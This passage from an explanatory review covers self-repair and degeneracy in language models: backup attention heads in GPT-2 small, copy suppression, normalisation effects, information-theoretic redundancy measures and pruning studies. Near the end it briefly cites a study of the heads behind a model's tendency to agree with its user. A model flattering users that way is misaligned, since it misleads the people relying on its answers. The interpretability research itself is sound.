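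The documented backups become more important when the name movers in particular are removed, rather than after serious damage of any kind. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those most like the name movers in depth, in how much their removal damaged the margin and in how far it shifted the model's output. They then removed each of the 16 best matches in place of the name movers. On new prompts, the documented backups scored only about 0.40 on average, which is worse than guessing.

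Testing the method on these eight heads is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had also identified them by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything. It contained five heads that attended to the right name and tended to copy names, but contributed little to the answer. Their method scored 0.983 on this list, while single ablations scored 0.444.

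### How much the backups carry

With the backups identified, Gong and colleagues could follow the answer as it moved from one group of heads to another. These are the direct contributions to the margin before and after they removed the name movers:

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
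| Total margin, including other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers contributed almost as much as the entire margin, yet removing them reduced the margin by only 0.28, or 11%. Wang and colleagues found a smaller loss of 5%, but the two teams used different prompts, and Gong and colleagues replaced the outputs with zeros instead of averages.

The eight backups gained 1.11 points, and the other 133 heads together gained slightly more, 1.16. Some of both gains may come from normalisation. Even so, the usual description, in which three heads fail and eight take over, leaves out about half of the heads' combined gain. Part of the other heads' gain presumably came from those that Wang and colleagues had seen lowering the right name's score less than before.

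An increase in a head's contribution doesn't prove that the model depends on it. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, which kept the backups from responding to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does offset part of the loss.

They also compared the damage from removing heads together with the sum of the damage from removing them one at a time:

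| Heads removed | Separate losses added up | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either the name movers or the backups does little damage, but removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together. For random groups of the same size, the combined damage equaled the sum. We would expect the extra damage if the name movers and the backups can compensate for each other. An investigator who removed the eleven heads one at a time would conclude that together they account for about a quarter of the margin, when they account for half.

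With all eleven heads removed, the margin is still 1.27, and the model ranks the right name higher on 71% of prompts. Other parts of the network must be able to supply some of the answer, which is consistent with the gaps that Wang and colleagues found in their own map.

These backups may not be dormant in the intact model. Their response grew steadily, with no sign of a sudden switch, as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers, or gradually turned the name movers down. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensation comes from connections already active in the intact model. This pattern fitted seven of the ten heads they could test on this task.

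### Other tasks and larger models

Nobody has documented backups in other models as thoroughly as in GPT-2 small, so Gong and colleagues needed a different test for those models. They used sequences of random tokens, with each sequence appearing twice. A model can predict the second copy using attention heads called induction heads, which find where the current token occurred before and repeat what came next. In each of eight models, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters, they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads that their method had selected. In every model this did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads, by a factor that ranged from 1.9 to 22 and averaged 6.7 across model families.

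This is weaker evidence than the results on GPT-2 small. Removing a head can do damage because the head was important all along, so the test doesn't show that the ten selected heads were backups. One of the gradient-based methods, which uses only the intact model, did slightly better, averaging 6.9. Gong and colleagues also checked directly whether their scores predicted how much each head contributed to repair, using 12 combinations of prompts and removed heads. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12.

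Other researchers have also found that removing a group of parts can do disproportionate damage. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes ablations of five induction heads, of the wider group of heads to which they belong, and of that group without the five. The damage from the two separate ablations did not sum to the damage from ablating the whole group. The paper treats this as a sign of redundancy, a word it uses for any parts that can compensate for one another. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that removing certain components of a list-sorting network lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1% when they were removed singly and by 43.8% when they were removed together. These figures are limited evidence of disproportionate damage, since the separate effects of 14 unrelated components could add up to about the same total.

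The amount of repair also varies with the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the task with Mary and John to test six Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and, because these heads contribute different amounts in different models, compared the models at the point where the ablated heads had been contributing 0.5 to the margin.

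The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than the whole loss. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about 0.12 of the 0.5, but it still had backups. In a test with a somewhat larger loss, Gupta and colleagues stopped the responding heads from changing their outputs, and the harm to the margin rose from 0.58 to 0.88.

The response also involved more heads in the larger model. In the model with 1 billion parameters, a single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response among the attention heads. In the model with 12 billion, reaching that share took 34 heads. A larger model has more heads, but the result at least resembles Whitacre's suggestion that many partly overlapping components can compensate together. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that some of the 34 heads may counteract one another, which could explain why so many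 heads compensate for so little overall.

Size can't be the only factor, though. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters recovered about a third of its loss, while the model McGrath and colleagues studied, which is almost the same size, recovered about 70% at its middle layers. The experiments differed in the task, the models' training and whether the researchers removed selected heads or whole layers, so a single percentage for how much language models repair themselves would mean little.

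Researchers have looked for backups of some abilities and found hardly any. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive. After removing each circuit, the researchers searched the rest of the model for another that could do the same job, and recovered almost nothing. They point out that their search could have missed a backup spread over a very large number of connections. If it didn't, these models learned the ability without a backup, even though many of their components write to the same residual stream.

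## What does the compensating?

Wang and colleagues and Gong and colleagues studied self-repair on narrow tasks, such as completing sentences about Mary and John. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in ordinary text. They removed one attention head at a time, replacing its output with what the same head had produced for an unrelated passage, and recorded the score of the correct next token. They defined

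self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, mainly in the later layers. It was usually partial, and the amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. On others it was negative, because later parts of the model worked less well without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

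The self-repair formula counts anything that offsets the loss of a head, whether or not another part has taken over that head's job. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, self-repair occurred even for some heads in the last layer. Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no later head or MLP could have replaced them.

### Amplifying what remains

The only step left after the last layer that could respond was normalisation. A head that helps to predict the right token tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it usually shrinks the stream and lowers the normalisation divisor from S to S′. For a head with nothing but normalisation after it, Rushing and Nanda derived

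change in the score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it raises S/S′ to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale makes up 0.19 points, more than a third of the head's contribution, because it applies to the whole score.

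The effect depends partly on how researchers ablate the head. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in a small Pythia model on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

They estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but this is a rough figure. Dividing the repair by the direct effect gave extreme values on some tokens, so they set values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalisation made up for about a third of the lost effect on most tokens, or that it more than made up for the lost effect on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the others.

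Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller share, at most 4.5% of the response they measured. But instead of deleting a component's signal, they replaced it with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream. They warn that their result does not apply to deletions.

However much of the compensation normalisation accounts for, it doesn't perform the missing head's function. It multiplies the scores of all tokens by the same factor, so apart from small fixed offsets it cannot change which token scores highest. If removing a head makes "football" score higher than "baseball", "football" will still score higher after normalisation.

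### Cancelling less

A later part can also appear to compensate because it had been cancelling some of the removed part's output. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, after the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in MLP layers.

It happens only if the later part responds to the removed one. If both respond separately to something earlier still, the cancellation continues after the removal. Suppose an early part adds x to a score and a later part adds −0.7x:

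| What the later part responds to | Score before removal | Score after removal | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early part | x − 0.7x = 0.3x | 0 | 0.7x |
| Something earlier still | x − 0.7x = 0.3x | −0.7x | 0 |

A relief valve on a water pump behaves like the later part in the first row. Suppose the pump delivers 10 litres a minute and the valve spills 7 of them to keep the pressure down, so the taps receive 3. If the pump fails, the valve closes and the taps lose 3 litres a minute, not 10. By the formula, the valve has repaired 7 litres of the loss, though it supplied no water.

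The best-understood case in a language model is attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its behaviour with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model tend to predict words that have already appeared, so they predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. To check that this copy suppression was the head's main role, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it did, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text remained.

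Copy suppression usually prevents mistakes, but in the sentences about Mary and John it lowers the right answer's score. The name movers raise the score of "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 lowers it. Removing the name movers leaves the head with less to suppress. This head and a similar one, 11.10, are the two that Wang and colleagues saw lowering the right name's score less after the knockout. McDougall and colleagues calculated that the two heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task.

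Copy suppression also helps to explain why small Pythia models recover so much more than large ones. Gupta and colleagues found that, before any damage, the suppressing heads lowered the right name's margin by about 1.1 points in the smallest model and by only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had much less suppression to release. When each model initially lost 0.5 points, reduced suppression recovered about 73% of the loss in the smallest model and little more than 10% in the largest.

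In their test with a larger initial loss, of about 0.8, Gupta and colleagues also held the suppressing heads fixed along with the backup heads:

| Fall in the margin | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All heads free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Backup heads held fixed | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Backup and suppressing heads held fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The negative figure means that the smallest model's margin rose slightly after the damage. Holding its backup heads fixed made little difference, but holding the suppressing heads fixed as well removed nearly all of the repair. In the largest model, the backup heads made more difference than the suppressing heads. The smallest model therefore recovers best, but it does not have the strongest evidence of backups.

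Some individual MLP neurons also lower the right token's score less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda removed a late attention head from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and examined the 11,008 neurons in its last MLP layer. On more than 40% of the tokens they tested, the neuron that responded most compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Across the models they examined, the neurons that responded most had usually been lowering the right token's score before the ablation.

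The neurons involved also varied with the text. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head from a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. So the layer probably has no fixed group of neurons that compensates for this head whenever it fails.

### Valves and tanks

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the release of existing opposition. They tested this by adjusting a signal gradually instead of deleting it. In each of four language models, they found one or two core neurons that carried about half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values for a matching statement with the opposite answer.

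If a later part were a spare that switched on when the core signal was lost, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, most of the later parts followed something close to a straight line:

contribution to the right answer = baseline + slope × core signal

The core signal is 1 in the intact model, 0 when it favours neither answer, and −1 when fully reversed. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative slope a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core signal weakens. Of the 81 later parts that the core neurons could affect, 52 were counterweights, 16 had positive slopes, and 13 had slopes they could not reliably distinguish from zero. When they tested GPT-2 small with two of the three name movers as the core, all seven heads that fitted the pattern were counterweights, and five of them were documented backups.

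However, a negative slope doesn't show whether a part merely stops opposing the right answer or helps to supply it. As a pump's pressure falls, a relief valve gradually closes and a roof tank releases more water. Both have a negative slope, but only the tank can supply the taps once the pump has stopped.

The baseline is more informative, because it estimates what a part contributes when the core signal is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues chose one counterweight neuron from each of the four models as an example. All four have negative baselines, so they count against the right answer even when the core signal is neutral. They support it only when the core signal pushes towards the wrong answer, because they are then opposing a mistake.

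The backup heads in GPT-2 small are more like tanks. McDougall and colleagues compared how they and the suppressing heads respond to the name movers:

| Type of head | When the name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its score |
| Backup head | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its score |

After the name movers are removed, a suppressing head attends to "Mary" less and so subtracts less from the margin, while a backup head attends to "Mary" more and so adds more to it. Both changes raise the margin, but only the backup head copies the name from the sentence, as the name movers did.

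### Several heads that could do the same job

Rushing and Nanda suggest an explanation for why a head that can copy the right name does so mainly when other heads are missing. It is based on the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that a language model builds its prediction in drafts, with each layer reducing the error in the draft it receives. On their account, an early part of the model writes a signal into the residual stream that a name needs copying, and several later heads can respond to it. The first of them copies the name and probably also writes a signal that the name has been copied, so the others contribute little. If researchers remove the first head, the signal to copy is still there and a later head responds to it.

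Some evidence supports this. Predictions read from the residual stream become more accurate as it passes through the layers, and a model can remain fairly accurate without its last layer. Rushing and Nanda also found that GPT-2 small's backup heads copy names in ordinary text, so copying is part of their normal behavior. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, skipping the layers between, the backup heads began to copy names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal in the residual stream.

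Rushing and Nanda also looked for the signal that a job is done. They added a head's own output to its input and ran the model again. Some heads then contributed less, and for one such head in GPT-2 medium, the reduction grew the more of its output they added. The hypothesis predicts this if a head's output includes the signal. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mix of both responses, so the experiment supports the hypothesis for only some heads.

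McDougall and colleagues had already tested whether backup heads respond to the right name's higher score. They kept the later heads from receiving the part of the name movers' output that raises this score. This made little difference to most backup heads, so they must respond mainly to something else in the name movers' output. It could be a signal that the job is done, but nobody has identified it.

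Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis as a general account of language models. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that models do not seem to repair the loss of induction heads or of heads that attend to the previous token. They suggest that a model may have dedicated heads for such basic jobs. Other jobs require several heads to work in sequence. For example, the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. A model may not be able to repeat such a sequence easily in later layers.

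The hypothesis also suggests that a single part could both cancel and supply. Suppose the ideal margin for the right name is 3, and a later layer always corrects half of the remaining error:

| | Margin before the later layer | The later layer adds | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| After removing a part worth 4 points | 1 | +1 | 2 |

The removed part contributed 4 points to the margin, but the final margin falls by only 2 because the later layer's contribution rises from −1 to 1. Half of that repair comes from the layer no longer cancelling (−1 to 0), and half comes from new support for the right name (0 to 1). If the removed part were the layer's only source of information about the right name, the layer could stop cancelling but could not provide the new support.

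Real models show some signs of this pattern. Gupta and colleagues found that in the four smaller Pythia models, the margin rose above its final value partway through the layers and then fell back. In the two largest, it was highest at the end. Wang and colleagues had also seen one of the two suppressing heads in GPT-2 small begin to raise the right name's score after the knockout, so the same head may be able to compensate both by suppressing the name less and by adding to its score.

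### Layers that partly undo each other

Cancellation is common even when researchers have not removed anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If each layer only built on the output of earlier layers, the similarities should be zero or positive.

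For layers further apart, they mostly were. But in five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first wrote. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the first layer's contribution before it reached the second. The second layer's opposition rose and fell nearly linearly with the strength of that contribution. When they removed the contribution, the second layer's output could point in the same direction as the contribution they had removed, especially in early layers. This looks more like one layer taking over from another. But Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing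 the contribution puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use, and that a different self-repair mechanism may be responsible.

The second layer reverses some parts of the first layer's output almost completely and strengthens others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several possible interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they have not tested this. At the end of the number "1,808,202", for example, one layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million".

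The architecture alone does not produce these corrections. In OLMo 7B, they showed no consistent pattern 5% of the way through training, but had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger. Patrawala and colleagues did not find them in the GPT-2 and Phi families. They suggest that dropout, which both families use, may be the reason, but they did not test this by training otherwise identical models with and without it.

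Where neighbouring layers correct each other, removing a layer should also remove some of the cancellation that follows it, so anti-erasure may be widespread in these models. It is less clear how much this affects the score of the right answer, because Patrawala and colleagues compared whole vectors rather than their effects on particular tokens. These corrections also can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because its model family doesn't have such corrections.

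### How much of the repair could be degeneracy?

Degeneracy requires a structurally different part that can do the lost part's job. Normalisation and anti-erasure don't meet this condition, because both can reduce the harm from an ablation in a model with no backups. Only the part of self-repair in which another component supplies what is missing could count as degeneracy.

Gupta and colleagues came closest to separating that part from the rest. They removed the ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name, and divided the repair by its source:

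| Source of the repair | Points recovered |
|---|---|
| Copy-suppressing heads subtracting less | 0.32 |
| All other remaining heads and MLP layers | 0.51 |
| Normalisation | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.97 |

About half of the repair came from components that might have been acting as backups. But the 0.51 also includes any neuron or head that was cancelling the answer but wasn't among the identified copy-suppressing heads. It is also a net figure, so components that began to lower the score may offset some of the support from others. The share that could be degeneracy might therefore be smaller or larger than half.

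The backup heads in GPT-2 small are the strongest candidates, because they can copy the right name from the sentence without the name movers. They are degenerate, rather than merely redundant, only if they do this differently from the name movers.

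## Are the backups copies, or different structures doing the same job?

Attention heads start from different random weights, so no two finish training with exactly the same ones. If any structural difference made two parts degenerate, every backup head would be degenerate, and calling one that would add no information.

Biologists have the same problem. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, a theoretical paper on the control of movement, point out that no two pools of motor neurons are identical, so almost everything in an animal would count as degenerate under a strictly structural test. They propose comparing what the parts do instead. Interchangeable parts succeed and fail together in all conditions, whereas different parts should respond differently in some. Researchers therefore can't recognise degeneracy from a single situation, however many parts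 do the job in it, and have to check whether the parts still behave alike when the situation changes.

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed measures of such overlap in 1999. Their formulas are a useful starting point for language models, but they separate copies from different structures less cleanly than the definitions do.

### Overlap in bits

The formulas use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A reliable report of the toss gives 1 bit of information about it, and a report of an unrelated toss gives none.

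Suppose a system has n elements and produces some output. Let I(k) be the information that k of the elements carry about the output, averaged over all subsets of that size, so that I(n) is the information in the whole system. As Paclet and Duprat restate them, the measures are

degeneracy = the sum, over every k from 1 to n, of I(k) − (k/n) × I(n)

redundancy = n × I(1) − I(n)

If the elements contributed separately, half of them would carry half of the information on average. Degeneracy adds up how far the subsets exceed their proportional share. Redundancy is the sum of the information in each single element minus the information in the whole. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, give another form of the degeneracy formula, which splits the system into two groups in every possible way and compares the information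 in the two groups with the information in the whole.

Four small systems illustrate the formulas. Each system has three elements, each a bit (0 or 1), and its output consists of all three values. The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| System | One element | Two elements (average) | All three | Degeneracy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
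| Two independent bits and their exclusive-or | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of one bit and an independent bit | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Three independent bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For the system with the exclusive-or, degeneracy is (1 − 2/3) + (2 − 4/3) + (2 − 2) = 1, and redundancy is 3 × 1 − 2 = 1. This system is the closest in the table to what Edelman and Gally meant by degeneracy, because none of its elements is a copy of another, but any two determine the third.

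However, three copies get the same degeneracy score. With plain mutual information, exact copies count as degenerate, although Paclet and Duprat write that a fully redundant system is not degenerate. A system of n copies of one bit scores (n − 1)/2, so ten copies score 4.5. No system of ten elements that together carry 1 bit can score higher, because each copy already carries the whole bit.

The formulas are better at distinguishing copies from different elements when two systems have the same redundancy. The exclusive-or system and the system with two copies and an independent bit both have a redundancy of 1, but the exclusive-or system has the higher degeneracy. Its overlap appears only when all three elements are present, while the other system's overlap is all within one pair. A researcher therefore needs to measure both redundancy and degeneracy. Even then, a single number for a system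 does not identify which of its elements overlap, a complaint Albert and colleagues make about the redundancy measure.

Redundancy is also a net figure, because subtracting information terms in this way mixes the information that elements share with synergy, the information that only a combination of them provides (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012). Suppose two elements both hold the same bit, each also holds a private bit, and the output reports the shared bit and the exclusive-or of the private ones. Each element alone carries 1 bit about the output, and the pair carries 2. The measured redundancy is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, although the elements do share a bit.

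### Why a perfect backup gets a negative score

The table uses plain mutual information, which measures how closely two things vary together but can't show which affects the other, or whether something else affects both. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman wanted to know what each element causes, so they injected random noise into one group of elements at a time, kept the rest still, and measured how much information about the noisy group reached the output.

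This makes a large difference for backups. Gong and colleagues' small example had the score q + (1 − q) × b, where q is 1 while the name movers work and b is 1 while a backup is present. Suppose a coin toss sets q to 0 or 1 while b stays at 1. The score is 1 either way, so the noise in q conveys nothing. The same happens if a coin toss sets b while q stays at 1. If two separate tosses set both, the score is 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, which amounts to 0.81 bits. The measures are then

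redundancy = 0 + 0 − 0.81 = −0.81

degeneracy = (0 − 0.81/2) + (0.81 − 0.81) = −0.41

A perfect backup therefore scores below zero on both measures. In the formulas, overlap is positive when each part has the effect by itself, as copies do in the table. In a backup system, neither part has a visible effect until the other is gone, which counts as synergy.

The ablations on GPT-2 small show the same pattern, measured in lost points instead of bits. The losses from removing the name movers and the backups separately add up to 0.67, and the loss from removing them together is 1.30. Subtracting the joint loss from that sum, as the redundancy formula does with information, gives −0.63.

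The amount of noise also matters. Albert and colleagues describe the 1999 method as using a small, fixed amount. Like gradients, small noise tests the network only near its normal state, so it could miss a backup that responds only to serious damage. Complete ablation would be better for finding such a backup.

Descriptions of the measure can be misleading on this point. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) describes a system as highly degenerate if disturbing a group of elements leaves the system's output unchanged. But by the formula, such a group carries no information about the output and so lowers the degeneracy score.

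Kocaoglu and Alexander also found a case in which the score moves the wrong way. They built random networks of ten on/off nodes and cut the connections step by step. This should have destroyed any ability to compensate, but the measured degeneracy rose. They suspected that isolated nodes were distorting the score by staying in one state. When they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, degeneracy fell as they cut more connections.

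Calculating the measures for a whole language model is impractical. Albert and colleagues note that a network of 100 nodes can be split into two groups in more than 10^30 ways, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small can be split in far more. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) also describes a full breakdown of the information in all of a model's units as intractable. But the three name movers and eight backups form only 2,047 subsets, so researchers could apply the 1999 measures to them.

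### Different networks that do the same task

Much of the machine learning research on degeneracy concerns solution degeneracy, the differences between separately trained networks that do the same task.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) give a clear example in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and feed their own activity back into themselves. In one task, the network received two pulses and had to produce a third so that all three were evenly spaced. Training used gaps of 20 to 50 steps.

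Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks on this task and found only a handful of distinct types of solution. One network effectively started a countdown at the first pulse and moved it back to an earlier point at the second. Another used separate patterns of activity for the two intervals and kept time during the first with something close to a repeating cycle. Both performed well on the intervals they had trained on. With longer intervals, the countdown could run out before the second pulse arrived, causing the first network to respond too early.

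In Yamaguti and Nakamura's (2026) *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, 20 networks learned to switch between four rhythms. All 20 used a largely separate population of neurons for the slowest rhythm, but they differed in how much the three faster rhythms shared neurons. Yamaguti and Nakamura call this variation between training runs a degeneracy of learned solutions.

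In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how much 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks differed in their weights, internal activity and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights less alike, so whether the same collection of networks counts as "more degenerate" depends on which of these is compared.

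Paclet and Duprat object to part of this approach, arguing that differences in weights and activity show how widely the solutions are spread, but not whether they are interchangeable. A study that used only those comparisons "would measure dispersion and call it degeneracy". They accept the test on unfamiliar inputs because it puts networks that perform equally well into conditions they were not trained for. Turner and colleagues' countdown network meets this standard, since a late pulse reveals a difference that does not show up in the training task.

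The objection is sound, but passing their test doesn't show that a network can survive damage. If the countdown network loses the neurons that keep its count, it can't use another network's cycle instead. Edelman and Gally's claim about artefacts concerns parts that can stand in for one another within a single system, so comparisons between networks are only indirect evidence about it.

A task can have many solutions while training keeps arriving at the same one, so the range of possible solutions is an even weaker guide to what one trained network contains. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies networks that had to store a number and reproduce it after a delay. A network can hold the number in one persistent pattern of activity, or pass it along a chain of patterns that amplifies it just before the network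 has to reproduce it. Both methods work, as do many others. But gradient descent from small starting weights, which Qian and Pehlevan describe as a tiebreaker among a vast number of solutions, reliably ends up close to the single persistent pattern.

### Spare directions are not spare parts

Degeneracy of the loss landscape is a different property, meaning that some changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, doubling the first weight and halving the second leaves the output unchanged, but neither weight can replace the other.

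In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of freedom in small trained networks. They ranked the directions in weight space by how much a small step along each changes the network's behaviour. Then they started from reference weights, such as the untrained ones, and restored the learned changes along only the highest-ranked directions. The behavioral recovery rank is the number of directions needed to regain a chosen level of performance.

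In one experiment, a "student" network learned to imitate a "teacher" network of fixed size. Each neuron added to the student brought 21 parameters. While the student was smaller than the teacher, each added neuron raised the rank by 10.8, so about half of the new parameters mattered. Once the student was larger, each added neuron raised it by only 1.7, or 8% of the new parameters, so nearly all of the additional capacity was spare.

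Matveev and colleagues then tried to remove the spare capacity by pruning (deleting weights or neurons from a trained network), using three methods without retraining. As the students grew beyond the teacher's size, all three methods had to keep more and more parameters to preserve performance, although the recovery rank had almost levelled off. This is probably because, as in the example of the two weights, each free direction can combine changes to weights all over the network, so it doesn't correspond to any one neuron or weight that could be removed.

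These results don't carry over directly to language models. When Matveev and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, the recovery rank kept rising as the networks grew. In the imitation experiment, adjusting the output layer after pruning recovered much of the lost performance, so better pruning could use more of the spare capacity. But the experiment still shows that a flat loss landscape is poor evidence of backups, because a network may have thousands of spare directions and no part that could take over from another.

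### Overlap across whole language models

Pruning studies of language models remove identifiable parts, such as attention heads or whole layers. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, deleted a large share of the attention heads from two trained transformers with little effect on performance, and some layers needed only one head. Gromov and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed up to half of the layers from some models before performance on question answering dropped sharply. They trained the pruned models a little further to repair the damage, so their result reflects both what the models could already do without those layers and what they learned afterwards.

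If a model still works well after a head is pruned, the head may have had a backup or may have done nothing useful, and a harmless gene deletion is ambiguous in the same way. When two heads can do the same job, either can be removed with little harm, but the model then needs the one that remains. The proportion of heads that a model can lose is therefore at best a rough measure of its spare capacity, and it does not measure how similar the spare heads are to the ones they replace.

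A more direct approach is to look for several circuits in one network that can each produce the behaviour with everything else switched off. Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit on simple logical functions such as exclusive-or, and found that multiple circuits could reproduce the same behaviour.

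Finding two such circuits isn't enough to show degeneracy, because they may share parts, and damage to a shared part could disable both. Circuits with no parts in common, or whose shared parts aren't essential, would be much stronger candidates. Researchers can't search a large language model for them this exhaustively, and the circuits they publish are usually the first adequate ones they find.

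Researchers can use information theory to survey a whole model if they limit themselves to pairs of parts. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded the size of every attention head's output while models from several families wrote 100-token answers. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the pair's activity over time was available from either head alone (redundancy) and how much required both (synergy). They then ranked the heads by whether their relationships with the others were mainly redundant or mainly synergistic.

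Redundancy dominated in the early and late layers, and synergy in the middle. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so it doesn't come from the architecture alone. Adding noise to the quarter of heads with the most synergy reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

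Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that redundancy makes the model robust. That is plausible, but disturbing heads that contribute little to mathematics would also do little harm. Gong and colleagues' comparison would help distinguish these explanations. If the redundant heads compensate for one another, disturbing a group of them should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

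Their redundancy also differs from Edelman and Gally's. They count two heads as redundant if the sizes of their outputs carry the same information, whether or not the heads are alike in structure. Output size doesn't show what a head writes, so one head might copy a name and another suppress it while their output sizes rise and fall together on every sentence. The method also uses the heads' own activity, whereas Tononi, Sporns and Edelman's 1999 measures used the system's output. It can point to regions of a model where backups might be common, but it can't identify a backup or show that one is degenerate.

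Some studies use the word "backup" more freely. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which traces the heads behind a model's tendency to agree with its user, describes three heads as "mutually substitutable backup heads". Two of them are in the same layer, so neither can respond to the other's removal within a single forward pass. They could still overlap if both write the same information and later layers need it only once. Both would then be doing the job all along, rather than one taking over when the other is removed. The paper's ablations do not establish how similar the two heads are.

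### Comparing the name movers with their backups

GPT-2 small remains the best place to look for degeneracy, because researchers have studied its backup heads individually. To tell whether these heads are copies, researchers need to compare what they do with the same input rather than their raw weights, because two heads can have very different weights and still perform the same calculation. Inside each head, one matrix extracts information from the words the head attends to, and another writes the result to the residual stream. Doubling every number in the first matrix and halving every number in the second changes the weights but leaves the head's output the same.

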